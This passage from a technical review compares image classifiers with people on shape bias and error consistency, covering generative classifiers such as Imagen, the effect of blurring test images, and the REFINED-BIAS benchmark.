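| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 2 billion | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels | 4 billion | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| People | – | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

ResNet-50's shape bias is 75 percentage points below people's, and ViT-22B narrows that gap by 66 points, or about 88%. ResNet-50's error consistency is 0.22 below people's, and ViT-22B narrows that gap by 0.05, or about 23%. ViT-22B's accuracy is 0.08 higher than people's.

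The two percentages come from different scales, so their exact ratio doesn't mean much. The second also depends on the version of ViT-22B. The 560-pixel version closes about a third of the error consistency gap, while the 224-pixel version is slightly further from people than ResNet-50 is. None of the three versions comes close to closing 88% of that gap.

The other rows show the same pattern. ViT-L has twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 and slightly exceeds human accuracy, yet its errors are no more human-like than ResNet-50's. OpenCLIP closes only about half of the shape bias gap, but its errors match people's a little better than those of the 384-pixel ViT-22B. The table shows that a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on the other. It can't show the cause, because these models differ in many ways besides shape bias.

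The 2021 study allows a closer comparison between transformers of the same size that Geirhos and colleagues list as trained on 1 million and 14 million pictures. The ViT-L trained on more data had higher accuracy (0.733 versus 0.706) but lower error consistency (0.206 versus 0.222). The same was true of the smaller ViT-B, with accuracy of 0.669 versus 0.658 and error consistency of 0.209 versus 0.223. The differences are small, and the team took the models from different code collections, so the training recipes may not match. But these results show no sign that more data made the errors more human-like.

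### Accuracy predicts human-like errors on some images only

The 2021 study did find that large models made nearly the same errors as people on one kind of picture, sketches. Most of the 52 models made very similar mistakes on sketches, whatever their architecture or training method, and formed a single cluster. People formed a separate cluster, but some of the models with more data, especially CLIP and SWSL, fell between the two. Geirhos and colleagues describe these as the first models to agree more with people than with standard models.

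But even CLIP averaged only 0.281 across all 17 image sets. When the team looked at the sets separately, they found two very different patterns.

People were more robust than the models on five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass filtered images). On these datasets, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people, so more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes. Training on more data improved both accuracy and error consistency. CLIP did best among the large-data models, but the two SWSL networks came close with a standard convolutional architecture.

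On the other twelve sets, the best models were more accurate than people. These sets were stylized pictures, greyscale, low contrast, high-pass filtering, phase noise, power equalisation, false colour, rotation, uniform noise and the three eidolon distortions. On these sets, more robust models did not make more human-like errors, and a large gap between model and human errors remained.

One plausible reason is that the five sets all remove fine surface detail or make it misleading. This leaves a model with little except the object's outline and overall form, which people also seem to use, so it should find the same pictures hard. Low contrast and false colours preserve much of the surface pattern, and a model may succeed by using detail that people ignore or can't make out in 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues similarly argue that a machine more accurate than people must be using features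 that people don't, so its errors should differ from theirs.

This explanation doesn't fit every set. Stylized pictures belong with the twelve even though their original texture has been replaced, and uniform noise also damages fine detail. Some of the split may instead be arithmetic, because a model's kappa can rise as its accuracy approaches the human level from below and has less room to rise once its accuracy passes that level. The team had not predicted the split before inspecting their results, so a test on new kinds of distortion would be useful.

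The split explains how a model's errors can be nearly human on sketches but very different overall. The twelve datasets make up about 70% of the benchmark score, so a model could match people on the other five and still have a large average gap.

#### Noisy Student

Noisy Student is the clearest case of accuracy without human-like errors. It ranks first of the 52 models on OOD accuracy, at 0.829, but 45th on error consistency, at 0.169. AlexNet has nearly the same error consistency, 0.165, with an accuracy of only 0.434. Presumably AlexNet misses many pictures that people find easy, while Noisy Student gets many right that people miss.

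Noisy Student also shows why raw agreement is misleading. It and a person are both right or both wrong on a 0.764 share of pictures, the highest of any model and slightly above CLIP's 0.758. After kappa corrects for chance agreement, CLIP stays at the top but Noisy Student drops to near the bottom.

### Whether more shape bias brings more human-like errors

If models and people make different mistakes mainly because people rely on shape, then raising a model's shape bias should bring its mistakes closer to people's. The full results from Geirhos and colleagues for the networks trained on stylized pictures to different degrees support this, at least on cue-conflict images:

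| Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

Error consistency rises by about 0.02 for every ten percentage points of shape bias. If that rate continued, a network with the human shape bias of 96% would reach about 0.23, well below the 0.331 between people. Shape bias therefore seems to account for only part of the difference, even on these images.

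The test also links the two measures by design. On cue-conflict images, the shape class is by definition the right answer, so a network that gives more shape answers also gets more images right. This brings its accuracy closer to people's, which by itself raises the maximum possible kappa.

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found a case where shape bias and error consistency diverged. They began with a BiT-M ResNet-50 and four vision transformers, all trained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. In this first comparison, on cue-conflict images, the transformers had both a higher shape bias and higher error consistency with people than the ResNet, as expected.

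Tuli and colleagues then fine-tuned the ResNet and the smallest transformer on altered ImageNet pictures. They rotated and blurred the pictures, cut out rectangles, distorted the colours, added noise and applied a filter that brings out edges. Shape bias rose in both models. But the ResNet's error consistency with people fell significantly, while the transformer's rose slightly but not significantly. They were surprised by the ResNet result because they had expected a more shape-biased model to make more human-like errors.

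One possible explanation is that shape bias can rise without any increase in shape answers. Suppose a model gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers before fine-tuning, a shape bias of 25%. If fine-tuning replaces 300 of the texture answers with other wrong answers, the shape bias rises to 40%, but the model still gets only the same number of images right. I don't know whether this happened to the ResNet, but it shows why the two measures need not move together.

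#### Which wrong answer a model gives

Tuli and colleagues also examined what models mistake objects for, which kappa ignores. With 16 classes there are 16 × 15 = 240 possible confusions, such as calling a car a truck. For each model, they calculated the share of its errors that fell into each of the 240 types. They compared these shares with people's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A smaller distance means a more human-like pattern of confusions.

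On this measure, the ResNet's wrong answers were more like people's than the transformers' were, although kappa had shown that the transformers were closer to people in which images they got wrong. After fine-tuning, the ResNet became significantly less human-like on this measure too.

One weakness of the result is that the team added the fine-class probabilities within each category instead of averaging them. This favours large categories such as dogs, which could easily affect which wrong answers a model gives and may also have affected the kappa values. The comparison before and after fine-tuning seems safer than the comparison between architectures, because the same rule applied to the same model both times, but neither is ideal.

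#### The same model with different prompts

CLIP's shape bias is much higher with a single prompt than with 80. According to Jaini and colleagues, its error consistency with people is 0.26 with one prompt and 0.28 with 80. The more shape-biased version therefore does not make more human-like errors, although the two versions also differ in accuracy.

However, the five networks with different amounts of adversarial training became both more shape-biased and more consistent with people over the full benchmark. Only some ways of increasing shape bias seem to make errors more human-like, so a high shape bias is weak evidence about which images a model will get wrong.

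### The shared-shortcut hypothesis

The high agreement between networks needs explaining as much as their low agreement with people does. One explanation, based on the shortcut argument of Geirhos and colleagues, is that models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. If a patch of fur is enough to identify most cats in ImageNet, any model that can detect fur may learn to rely on it, and the models that do will all fail on a cat without visible fur.

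The idea fits an older finding that adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool one network, often fool other networks too. We would expect this if the networks rely on the same cues.

The team drew two predictions from the hypothesis. First, shared training data should matter more for agreement than a shared architecture, as the comparison with VGG-16 already suggested. Second, an ordinary ResNet-50 should agree more with a flexible model than with one whose design prevents it from using many of the same cues. They chose ViT-S, a small vision transformer, as the flexible model and BagNet-9, the BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, as the constrained one.

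The table gives the error consistency of each model with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylized data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, flexible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, constrained | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

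Both predictions hold on all five sets, though ViT-S and BagNet-9 barely differ on cue-conflict images (0.48 against 0.44). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn something close to ResNet-50's rule for these images. That seems likely to me, since ResNet-50 mostly follows texture on them and small patches contain a lot of texture. The team also acknowledges that the hypothesis might be wrong, and proposes testing increasingly constrained versions of one model.

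Differences in accuracy complicate both tests. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures has a large advantage on the stylized set, so the low kappa of 0.09 there is not very surprising. BagNet-9 is also a much weaker classifier than ViT-S. Low agreement could therefore partly reflect how many images the models get wrong rather than which cues they use. A fairer test would match the models on accuracy first.

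Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that more data will make a model's errors human-like. A larger dataset may remove some of ImageNet's shortcuts but still contain others. That would fit the mixed results for large models. CLIP and SWSL fall outside the main cluster on sketches, but Noisy Student's errors remain far from people's on average. Jaini and colleagues later added ViT-22B and another CLIP model to the comparison. They still found that discriminative classifiers, which map a picture directly to a label or a matching text, made similar errors on cue-conflict images.

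The kappa values suggest that ImageNet-trained models have a good deal in common, but they can't show which shortcuts the models use. The results with stylized pictures point to texture as part of what the models share. Finding out what else they use requires changing one kind of image information at a time and checking whether their errors move closer to people's.

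## The case that the training objective or image sharpness explains the gap

Nearly all the large models described so far are discriminative classifiers. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested three generative classifiers, which are image generators used to classify images. One of them, Imagen, set records for both shape bias and error consistency, and the researchers suspected that the way it was trained was responsible. In 2026, another group argued that Imagen did better because it was given blurrier images than the other models. They showed that blurring the images makes a discriminative classifier's errors more human-like than Imagen's.

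Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in 1867 that people see by inferring what could have caused the light reaching their eyes. That requires an internal model of how objects produce images, which is roughly what an image generator has. If generative training had made Imagen's errors more human-like, that would have been weak evidence that human vision works in a similar way.

### How an image generator classifies a picture

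Imagen is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. In training, it receives a photograph with random noise added, along with a caption, and learns to predict the clean photograph. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turned such a model into a classifier as follows:

1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "A bad photo of a cat".
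2. Add random noise to the picture.
3. Have the model reconstruct the picture from the noisy version, once for each prompt.
4. Measure the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original.
5. Repeat with fresh noise of different strengths, average the errors for each class and choose the class with the smallest average.

Suppose the picture is a cat with elephant skin. The noise hides part of it, and the model uses the prompt to fill that part in. With the prompt for a cat, the model should put ears and legs about where the original has them, so the error is small, but with the prompt for an oven it tends to put edges in the wrong places.

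The method follows from Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, the most probable label for a picture is the label under which that picture is most probable. A diffusion model can't calculate this probability exactly, but its reconstruction error gives an approximate bound on it, so the label with the smallest error stands in for the most probable one. The score for each label is

score(label) = average of w(t) × ‖x − x̂(t, label)‖²

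Here x is the original picture, x̂ is the reconstruction and t is the noise level, from 0 to 1. The weight w(t) is exp(−7t), so lightly noised versions count most. It falls from 1 at t = 0 to about 0.03 at t = 0.5 and about 0.001 at t = 1. Clark and Jaini chose this formula because it resembled the weights they had learned from one collection of small photographs.

Scoring every class many times is slow. Clark and Jaini cut the computation by a factor of up to 1,000, mainly by reusing the same noise for every class and dropping implausible classes early, but they still didn't consider the method practical for everyday classification.

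Of the other two generators, Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in a compressed code for the picture instead of in the pixels. Parti, which isn't a diffusion model, turns the picture into a sequence of discrete codes and predicts each code from the earlier ones. This gives an exact probability for the picture without added noise.

Imagen first makes a 64 × 64 pixel image, and two further models then enlarge it. Clark and Jaini used only the first model, because the other two follow the small image closely and barely respond to the prompt, which makes them poor classifiers. They therefore had to shrink every test image to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it.

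### The 2023 results

Jaini and colleagues ran the three generators on the model-vs-human benchmark and compared them with CLIP and other discriminative models.

| Observer | Input size (pixels) | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 × 64 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 × 256 | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
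| CLIP, 1 prompt | 224 × 224 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 × 224 | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| People | – | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

All three generators have a shape bias within the range for individual people, which is 92% to 99%. The previous record was ViT-22B's 87%. Imagen trained on about 860 million images, roughly a fifth as many as ViT-22B, so a high shape bias evidently doesn't require a dataset as large as ViT-22B's. For CLIP, the fairest comparison is the 80% it scored with one prompt, since the generators also used one prompt per class.

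Clark and Jaini found that the generators also named the shape class more often when every cue-conflict image counted, including those on which a model chose neither cue. Imagen named it on 84.4% of the images and Stable Diffusion on 72.5%, compared with 68.7% for ViT-22B and 51.6% for CLIP. The generators' errors on these images were also more like people's than the discriminative models' errors were.

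The generative models' advantage in error consistency is much smaller over the whole benchmark. Imagen scores 0.309, only 0.028 above the previous best, shared by CLIP and the 560-pixel ViT-22B. Stable Diffusion is about level with the 384-pixel ViT-22B, and Parti is not far above the standard ResNet-50. The claim that generative training produces human-like errors therefore depends mostly on Imagen, the only one of the three that received shrunken images.

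Jaini and colleagues found some other evidence of human-like perception. When they gave generators a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, prompting for a duck produced one facing left and prompting for a rabbit produced one facing right, as people see them. But all three classifiers were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and the generators had trouble producing them on request.

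### The diffusion noise explanation

Jaini and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models' reconstructions usually lacked texture. They suggested that learning to remove noise makes a model rely more on low spatial frequencies (the coarse structure of a picture), and therefore on shape. Imagen was as accurate as people on blurred pictures but much less accurate than people on high-pass filtered ones. Across about 60 models, accuracy on blurred pictures correlated with shape bias (r = 0.59).

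Low image resolution may explain the high-pass result more simply than the weighting of noise levels, the cause Jaini and colleagues gave. A picture that contains only fine detail loses most of its content when shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

To test the effect of noise directly, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with a random amount of diffusion-style noise added each time. Because the noise made the task harder, they trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90.

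| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

They concluded that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor in the generators' shape bias, but said that the data, the language model and generative training itself might also matter.

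This experiment counts against the view that the generative objective matters, because noise raised the shape bias of the ResNet-50, a discriminative classifier, without any generative training. A good part of the increase, from 57% to 78%, came from adding noise to the test pictures, which can't have changed what the network had learned. Random noise acts somewhat like a blur. It hides fine detail first because photographs have much less contrast at fine scales than at coarse ones. The noise also made the network's errors less human-like than those of the standard ResNet-50.

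Noise can't be the whole explanation either, since Parti has a shape bias of 92% and uses no diffusion noise. Jaini and colleagues also tested two CapPa models, which generate captions from images. Both were more shape-biased than most discriminative models but less so than the three image generators. Generative training of any kind may help, but the CapPa models also learned from 9 billion image-text pairs, so the amount of data is another possible reason.

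### Blurring the pictures for an ordinary classifier

Wolff and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proposed that shrinking the images explained Imagen's results. An image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 light-dark cycles across its width, while one 64 pixels wide can hold only 32. Shrinking is therefore a form of low-pass filtering. If it made Imagen more human-like, it should do the same for a discriminative model.

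Wolff, Rusak and Brendel, three members of the team, had reported an early version of the idea in a 2024 workshop paper, *Removing High Frequency Information Improves DNN Behavioral Alignment*. Clark and Jaini had nearly run the same test in 2023. They shrank ordinary photographs to 64 × 64 pixels for CLIP too, to make the comparison with Imagen fairer, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.1% to 63.4%, about the same as Imagen's 62.7%. But they gave only one score for CLIP on the cue-conflict images, apparently at full resolution.

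For the main experiment, Wolff and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, the most human-like model they had access to. They altered only the test pictures. In one version they shrank each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The width of the blur, σ, sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance.

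| Observer | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, sharp pictures | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Same model, shrunk to 64 × 64 and re-enlarged | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Same model, blurred with σ = 2.5 pixels | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| People | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

With a blur of 2.5 pixels, OpenCLIP matches the human averages for shape bias and accuracy and has higher error consistency than Imagen. The blur closes 0.09 of the 0.15 gap in error consistency between OpenCLIP and people. ResNet-50 and the 384-pixel ViT-22B differ in error consistency by only 0.05, despite a roughly 3,000-fold difference in training data.

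Shape bias kept rising as the blur grew stronger, but error consistency peaked and then fell, presumably because the model began to fail on pictures that people still recognise. High-pass filtering, which removes coarse structure instead of fine detail, sharply reduced accuracy and led to low error consistency. So the improvement seems to depend on removing fine detail, rather than on damaging the pictures in just any way.

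The blur also improved OpenCLIP's agreement with people across the benchmark's different kinds of distortion. Wolff and colleagues tried filtering on a standard ResNet, SWSL, BiT-M, ordinary vision transformers, Noisy Student and other OpenCLIP models, and both measures rose for almost all of them. With a blur of 3 pixels and no extra training, a ResNet-101 had a shape bias of 80%, slightly above the 78% that Jaini and colleagues got by training a ResNet-50 with noise and testing it on noisy pictures.

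*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already provided some evidence that changing the test images can have this effect. On the original cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 had its usual shape bias of 21%. Masking the texture outside the object raised the bias to 66%, and then shrinking the masked images to half size raised it to 88%.

### Contrast sensitivity and the 200 ms exposure

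Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurred pictures make a model agree with people who saw sharp ones because the human visual system had already filtered the pictures. The optics of the eye blur the incoming light, the retina has a limited number of receptors, and the next stages of neural processing lose more detail, so the neurons that recognise objects never receive the full picture.

Vision scientists summarise these losses with the contrast sensitivity function. They show someone a pattern of light and dark stripes and find the lowest contrast at which the person can detect it. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast, so someone who needs 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. They repeat the test with wider and narrower stripes to get sensitivity as a function of spatial frequency, measured in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle.

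When people have plenty of time to look at a striped pattern, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width and less sensitive to very wide or very narrow ones. If the pattern flickers or moves, their peak sensitivity shifts towards wider stripes as the flicker or motion gets faster. Eventually they are most sensitive to the widest stripes and steadily less sensitive to narrower ones, so the visual system acts as a low-pass filter, much like a blur.

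Wolff and colleagues estimated what people could see in the benchmark, which showed each picture for 200 ms. A flash like this contains both slow and fast changes, so they took Donald Kelly's 1979 mathematical model of contrast sensitivity and combined its values over all the rates of change in the flash. They then compared the resulting curve with Gaussian blurs of different widths, giving more weight to the coarse scales where natural pictures have most of their contrast. The best match was a blur of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave OpenCLIP its highest error consistency. That blur halves the contrast of patterns with about 17 cycles across the picture, or roughly six cycles per degree on the benchmark's screen.

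Wolff and colleagues also cite studies finding that neural networks' contrast sensitivity resembles that of people with unlimited viewing time. On this view, a model given sharp images is like a person with no time limit, and blurring the images compensates for the human participants' short viewing time.

The account is plausible, but it comes from a single paper and relies on contrast sensitivity, which describes only the faintest pattern that people can detect. Much of the detail in an ordinary photograph has far more contrast than that, and people may lose less of this strong detail than of faint detail.

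### How far the filters depend on the benchmark

Wolff and colleagues chose a blur of 2.5 pixels because it gave the best agreement with the benchmark's human data, then reported the score on the same data, so their 0.37 is slightly too favourable. The problem is probably small, because tuning only the blur allows little overfitting and low-pass filtering helped almost every model they tried.

Overfitting is a more serious concern for the filter that the team optimised directly. They used an algorithm to set how much of each spatial frequency to keep, so that OpenCLIP would be right and wrong on the same pictures as people. The filter reached an error consistency of 0.38, the highest in the study. But it had 12,544 adjustable values, and the team fitted them to fewer than 12,000 pictures without holding any back for testing. They did penalise complicated filters, and they acknowledge that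 some irregularities in the result may be due to overfitting. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would do on new pictures. The result is still informative, because the algorithm could have kept any frequencies and kept mostly the low ones.

The best evidence comes from using the contrast sensitivity function itself as the filter. Its shape comes from Kelly's measurements of people looking at gratings. The researchers made a few decisions by hand, such as leaving average brightness unchanged, but they didn't tune the filter to answers on the benchmark. It gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best Gaussian blur.

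Blurring may also have raised OpenCLIP's error consistency partly by lowering its accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. Kappa has more room to rise when two observers are equally accurate (on this benchmark it could in principle reach 0.674), and the OpenCLIP models tended to agree most with people when their accuracy matched the human level. But matching accuracy isn't enough by itself. CLIP with 80 prompts and Imagen both have an accuracy of 0.71, yet their error consistency is 0.28 and 0.31. We can't tell from the high-pass test how much of the improvement comes from accuracy, because accuracy fell too far. A useful test would be to lower OpenCLIP's accuracy to 0.72 in several other ways and see whether any of them raise error consistency as much as blurring does.

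### What is left for the training objective

Shrinking the pictures can explain Imagen's results, but not those of Stable Diffusion and Parti. Jaini and colleagues gave these two models pictures of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels, which are larger than the originals, and their shape biases were still 93% and 92%. Both models first compress the picture into a code, which might discard some texture, but they also did better than Imagen on high-pass filtered pictures, so they evidently keep a fair amount of fine detail.

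Image sharpness therefore seems to explain Imagen's record error consistency well, but it explains the high shape bias of all three generators poorly. Wolff and colleagues have shown that a model can make human-like errors without a generative objective, but their result doesn't settle whether such an objective has an effect of its own.

Testing this requires changing the objective and nothing else. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues did so in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (May 2026), and they cite the blur result as one reason a controlled comparison was necessary. They used joint energy-based models, which have one output per class, like an ordinary classifier. Comparing the outputs gives the probability of each label, and adding up their exponentials gives a score for how plausible the picture itself is. Training can therefore reward correct labels, a good model of what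 pictures look like, or any mixture of the two. The team trained 11 versions of one network on ImageNet, raising the generative share of the objective from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Shape bias rose steadily as the generative objective got more weight, and the best mixed networks reached almost 70%. The proposed explanation is that texture may be enough to predict a label, but a network must represent an image's overall structure to distinguish plausible images from implausible ones. Error consistency was highest when the two objectives had roughly equal weight, but it was still lower than Imagen's and Stable Diffusion's.

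This is the best available evidence that the objective has its own effect on shape bias, because architecture and data stayed the same. But generative training may itself teach a network to give less weight to fine detail, in which case the objective and image sharpness explanations overlap. Chang Ortega and colleagues adjusted the cue-conflict images step by step so that each network scored them as more plausible. In networks with a generative share of at least 0.3, this weakened the fine texture, kept the overall shape and raised shape bias. It had almost no effect in the purely discriminative network.

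Their broader claim that a mixture is always best is less convincing for shape bias. A purely generative network never learns which output stands for which class, so it had little chance of ranking first, and the team excluded it from part of the analysis for that reason. The networks were also small by current standards and trained only on ImageNet. Blurring the test pictures for all 11 networks would show how much of the difference between them comes from fine detail, but the study doesn't include that test.

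Recent results conflict on whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts more generally. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they do better than discriminative ones when the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with an OpenCLIP model that used the same text encoder. The diffusion classifiers were better at matching attributes such as colour to the right object, but they relied considerably more on the background and on shortcuts involving the size and order of objects. Neither result concerns agreement with human errors, but the second suggests that a generative classifier can have a human-level shape bias and still use cues that have little to do with the object.

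A brief search found no independent replication of the blur result, and no reply to it other than the study by Chang Ortega and colleagues.

### The model still uses fine detail in sharp pictures

Blurring removes fine detail from the images but leaves OpenCLIP's weights unchanged. When the images are sharp again, the model uses that detail, and its shape bias returns to 60% and its error consistency to 0.28. The experiment therefore does more to explain the mismatch with people than to fix it. It suggests that fine detail accounts for much of the mismatch, because the model uses it and people who see an image for 200 ms mostly can't.

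The loss of accuracy fits this reading. When blur removes fine detail, OpenCLIP classifies 6 percentage points fewer images correctly, but its successes and failures look more like people's. Blurring the test images would therefore probably help a neuroscientist who wants to predict human errors, though sharp images are better for classification accuracy. Changing what the model itself relies on would require changing its training, and training on blurred images has so far improved error consistency much less than blurring the test images.

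The benchmark's brief exposures may also be the reason people don't use fine detail. With more time, they could presumably use some of the detail they miss, but Wolff and colleagues did not test longer exposures.

If larger models depended less on fine detail, they should need less blur to match people. Wolff and colleagues looked for the best blur width in OpenCLIP vision transformers of several sizes and found that it was fairly stable, but tended to be slightly wider for the larger models. This gives no sign that larger models rely less on fine detail, but it isn't strong evidence that they rely on it more. The larger models also cut images into smaller patches, which may itself encourage the use of fine texture. They may also need more blur simply because they start out more accurate and must lose more accuracy to reach the human level. Since all of these models learned from the same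 2 billion images, the comparison can't show whether more training data changes how much blur a model needs.

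## Whether a high shape bias shows that a model recognises objects by shape

Blurring the test pictures raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 60% to 96% without changing the model, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at recognising shapes. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a model prefers, but not its dependence on a cue, which is how much worse it does when that cue is missing.

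A model might be able to recognise a cat from its outline alone or from its fur alone, but classify by the fur when the two conflict. Its shape bias would be 0%, but it wouldn't depend on texture, because it would still recognise a cat without visible fur. Conversely, a model may have a high shape bias simply because it is bad at recognising textures.

### A high score with few correct shapes

Suppose a model gives 100 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 1,095 answers that match neither on the 1,200 cue-conflict images. Its shape bias is 100 ÷ 105, or 95%, about the same as people's. But it names the right shape on only 8% of the images, while people do so on about 78%. Kim and colleagues make the same point with two models that both have a shape bias of 80%. One names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, and the other names 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures.

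Something like this happens with real networks. Kim and colleagues tested ResNets after rounding their numbers from 32 bits to as few as 2, which engineers do to make networks smaller and faster. As precision fell, ImageNet accuracy fell but shape bias rose. Rounding can hardly have taught the networks anything about shape, so the number of texture answers presumably fell faster than the number of shape answers.

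### Prompts and other ways of getting an answer

Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one prompt and 57% with 80 prompts, but a gap this large seems to be unusual. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested the large version of CLIP with the same 80 prompts, with "a photo of a" before the class name, and with the class name alone, and found shape biases of 61%, 60% and 60%. The 80% may come from the word "bad" in Jaini and colleagues' single prompt, from a different size of CLIP or from some other detail of the test. That prompt also lowered CLIP's accuracy on the whole benchmark, so it did not simply make CLIP better at recognising shapes.

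Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which connect an image encoder (often CLIP) to a large language model and answer questions in words. They showed each model cue-conflict images, listed the 16 classes and asked which one best described each image. Most of the models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, chose shape more often than texture, scoring between 53% and 74%. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4V, at 48%.

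The team then tried to shift these scores by changing only the prompt. They asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture", and they had another language model write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy of each attempt as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. A neutral prompt gave 68%, so prompts moved the model much further towards texture than towards shape. The team searched for prompts on the same images it used for the final scores, so the range might be narrower on new images.

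Instructions also change people's shape bias, which fell to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to report the texture. In both cases the observer can evidently use either cue, and the score measures which one the observer reports under a given instruction.

Further training can change shape bias more than prompts can. Gavrikov and colleagues found that one version of CLIP had a shape bias of 60% as released but only 32% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its answers still matched either the shape or the texture about as often as before (83% of images, compared with 84%), so texture answers had mostly replaced the lost shape answers. Training on 400 million web pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting preference for shape. But fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, as ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87% after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

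Kim and colleagues also object to limiting a model's answers to the benchmark's classes. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape on 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restriction, they named the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to describe the model by itself. But the human participants also had to choose from 16 classes, so comparing the model with people requires a similar restriction.

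### Problems with the cue-conflict images

In a cue-conflict image, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up much more of the image than the object's outline does. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on a version with the background texture masked out. Shape bias, corrected for how well each model recognises shapes, rose substantially across the models. Masking raised it in ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized pictures would have. This agrees with the 2022 result for a ResNet-50 on masked images.

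Much of the texture bias therefore comes from how much texture the images contain. People still chose shape on the unmasked images, so people and networks do differ, but the size of the difference depends heavily on this feature of the test images.

Another problem is that people often can't tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed with each other more on shape (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73) than on texture (0.29). Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two people and, unlike error consistency, it compares the answers themselves.

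This may have raised the human score of 96%, because people can hardly prefer a texture they can't identify. They might show a weaker preference for shape on images where both cues were clear. The selection of source images may have added to the problem, because it ensured that networks could recognise each texture but didn't ensure that people could.

Some of the criticism overstates how bad the images are. Gavrikov and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models and found only 6 of the 1,200 images on which every model named neither cue. So nearly every image contains at least one cue that some model can recognise, though this doesn't show that both cues are clear.

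### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement set, REFINED-BIAS, that tests shape and texture on separate pictures. It has 20 classes with 300 pictures each. Ten classes, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape. For these, they blurred away the surface pattern and drew the object's contours in white on black. The other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. For these, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them.

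People found these pictures much easier. The 66 participants got 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures right, and their agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The new measure uses the model's full ranking of classes instead of just its top answer. For each picture, the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class. If the correct class comes first on one shape picture, second on another and hundredth on a third, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.50. Kim and colleagues call this average the model's shape sensitivity, and they calculate texture sensitivity in the same way from the texture pictures. Shape preference is then

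shape preference = shape sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

Model rankings change a great deal. The table compares three ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. Mixed augmentation means blending pairs of training pictures and altering or covering parts of them.

| Training method | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
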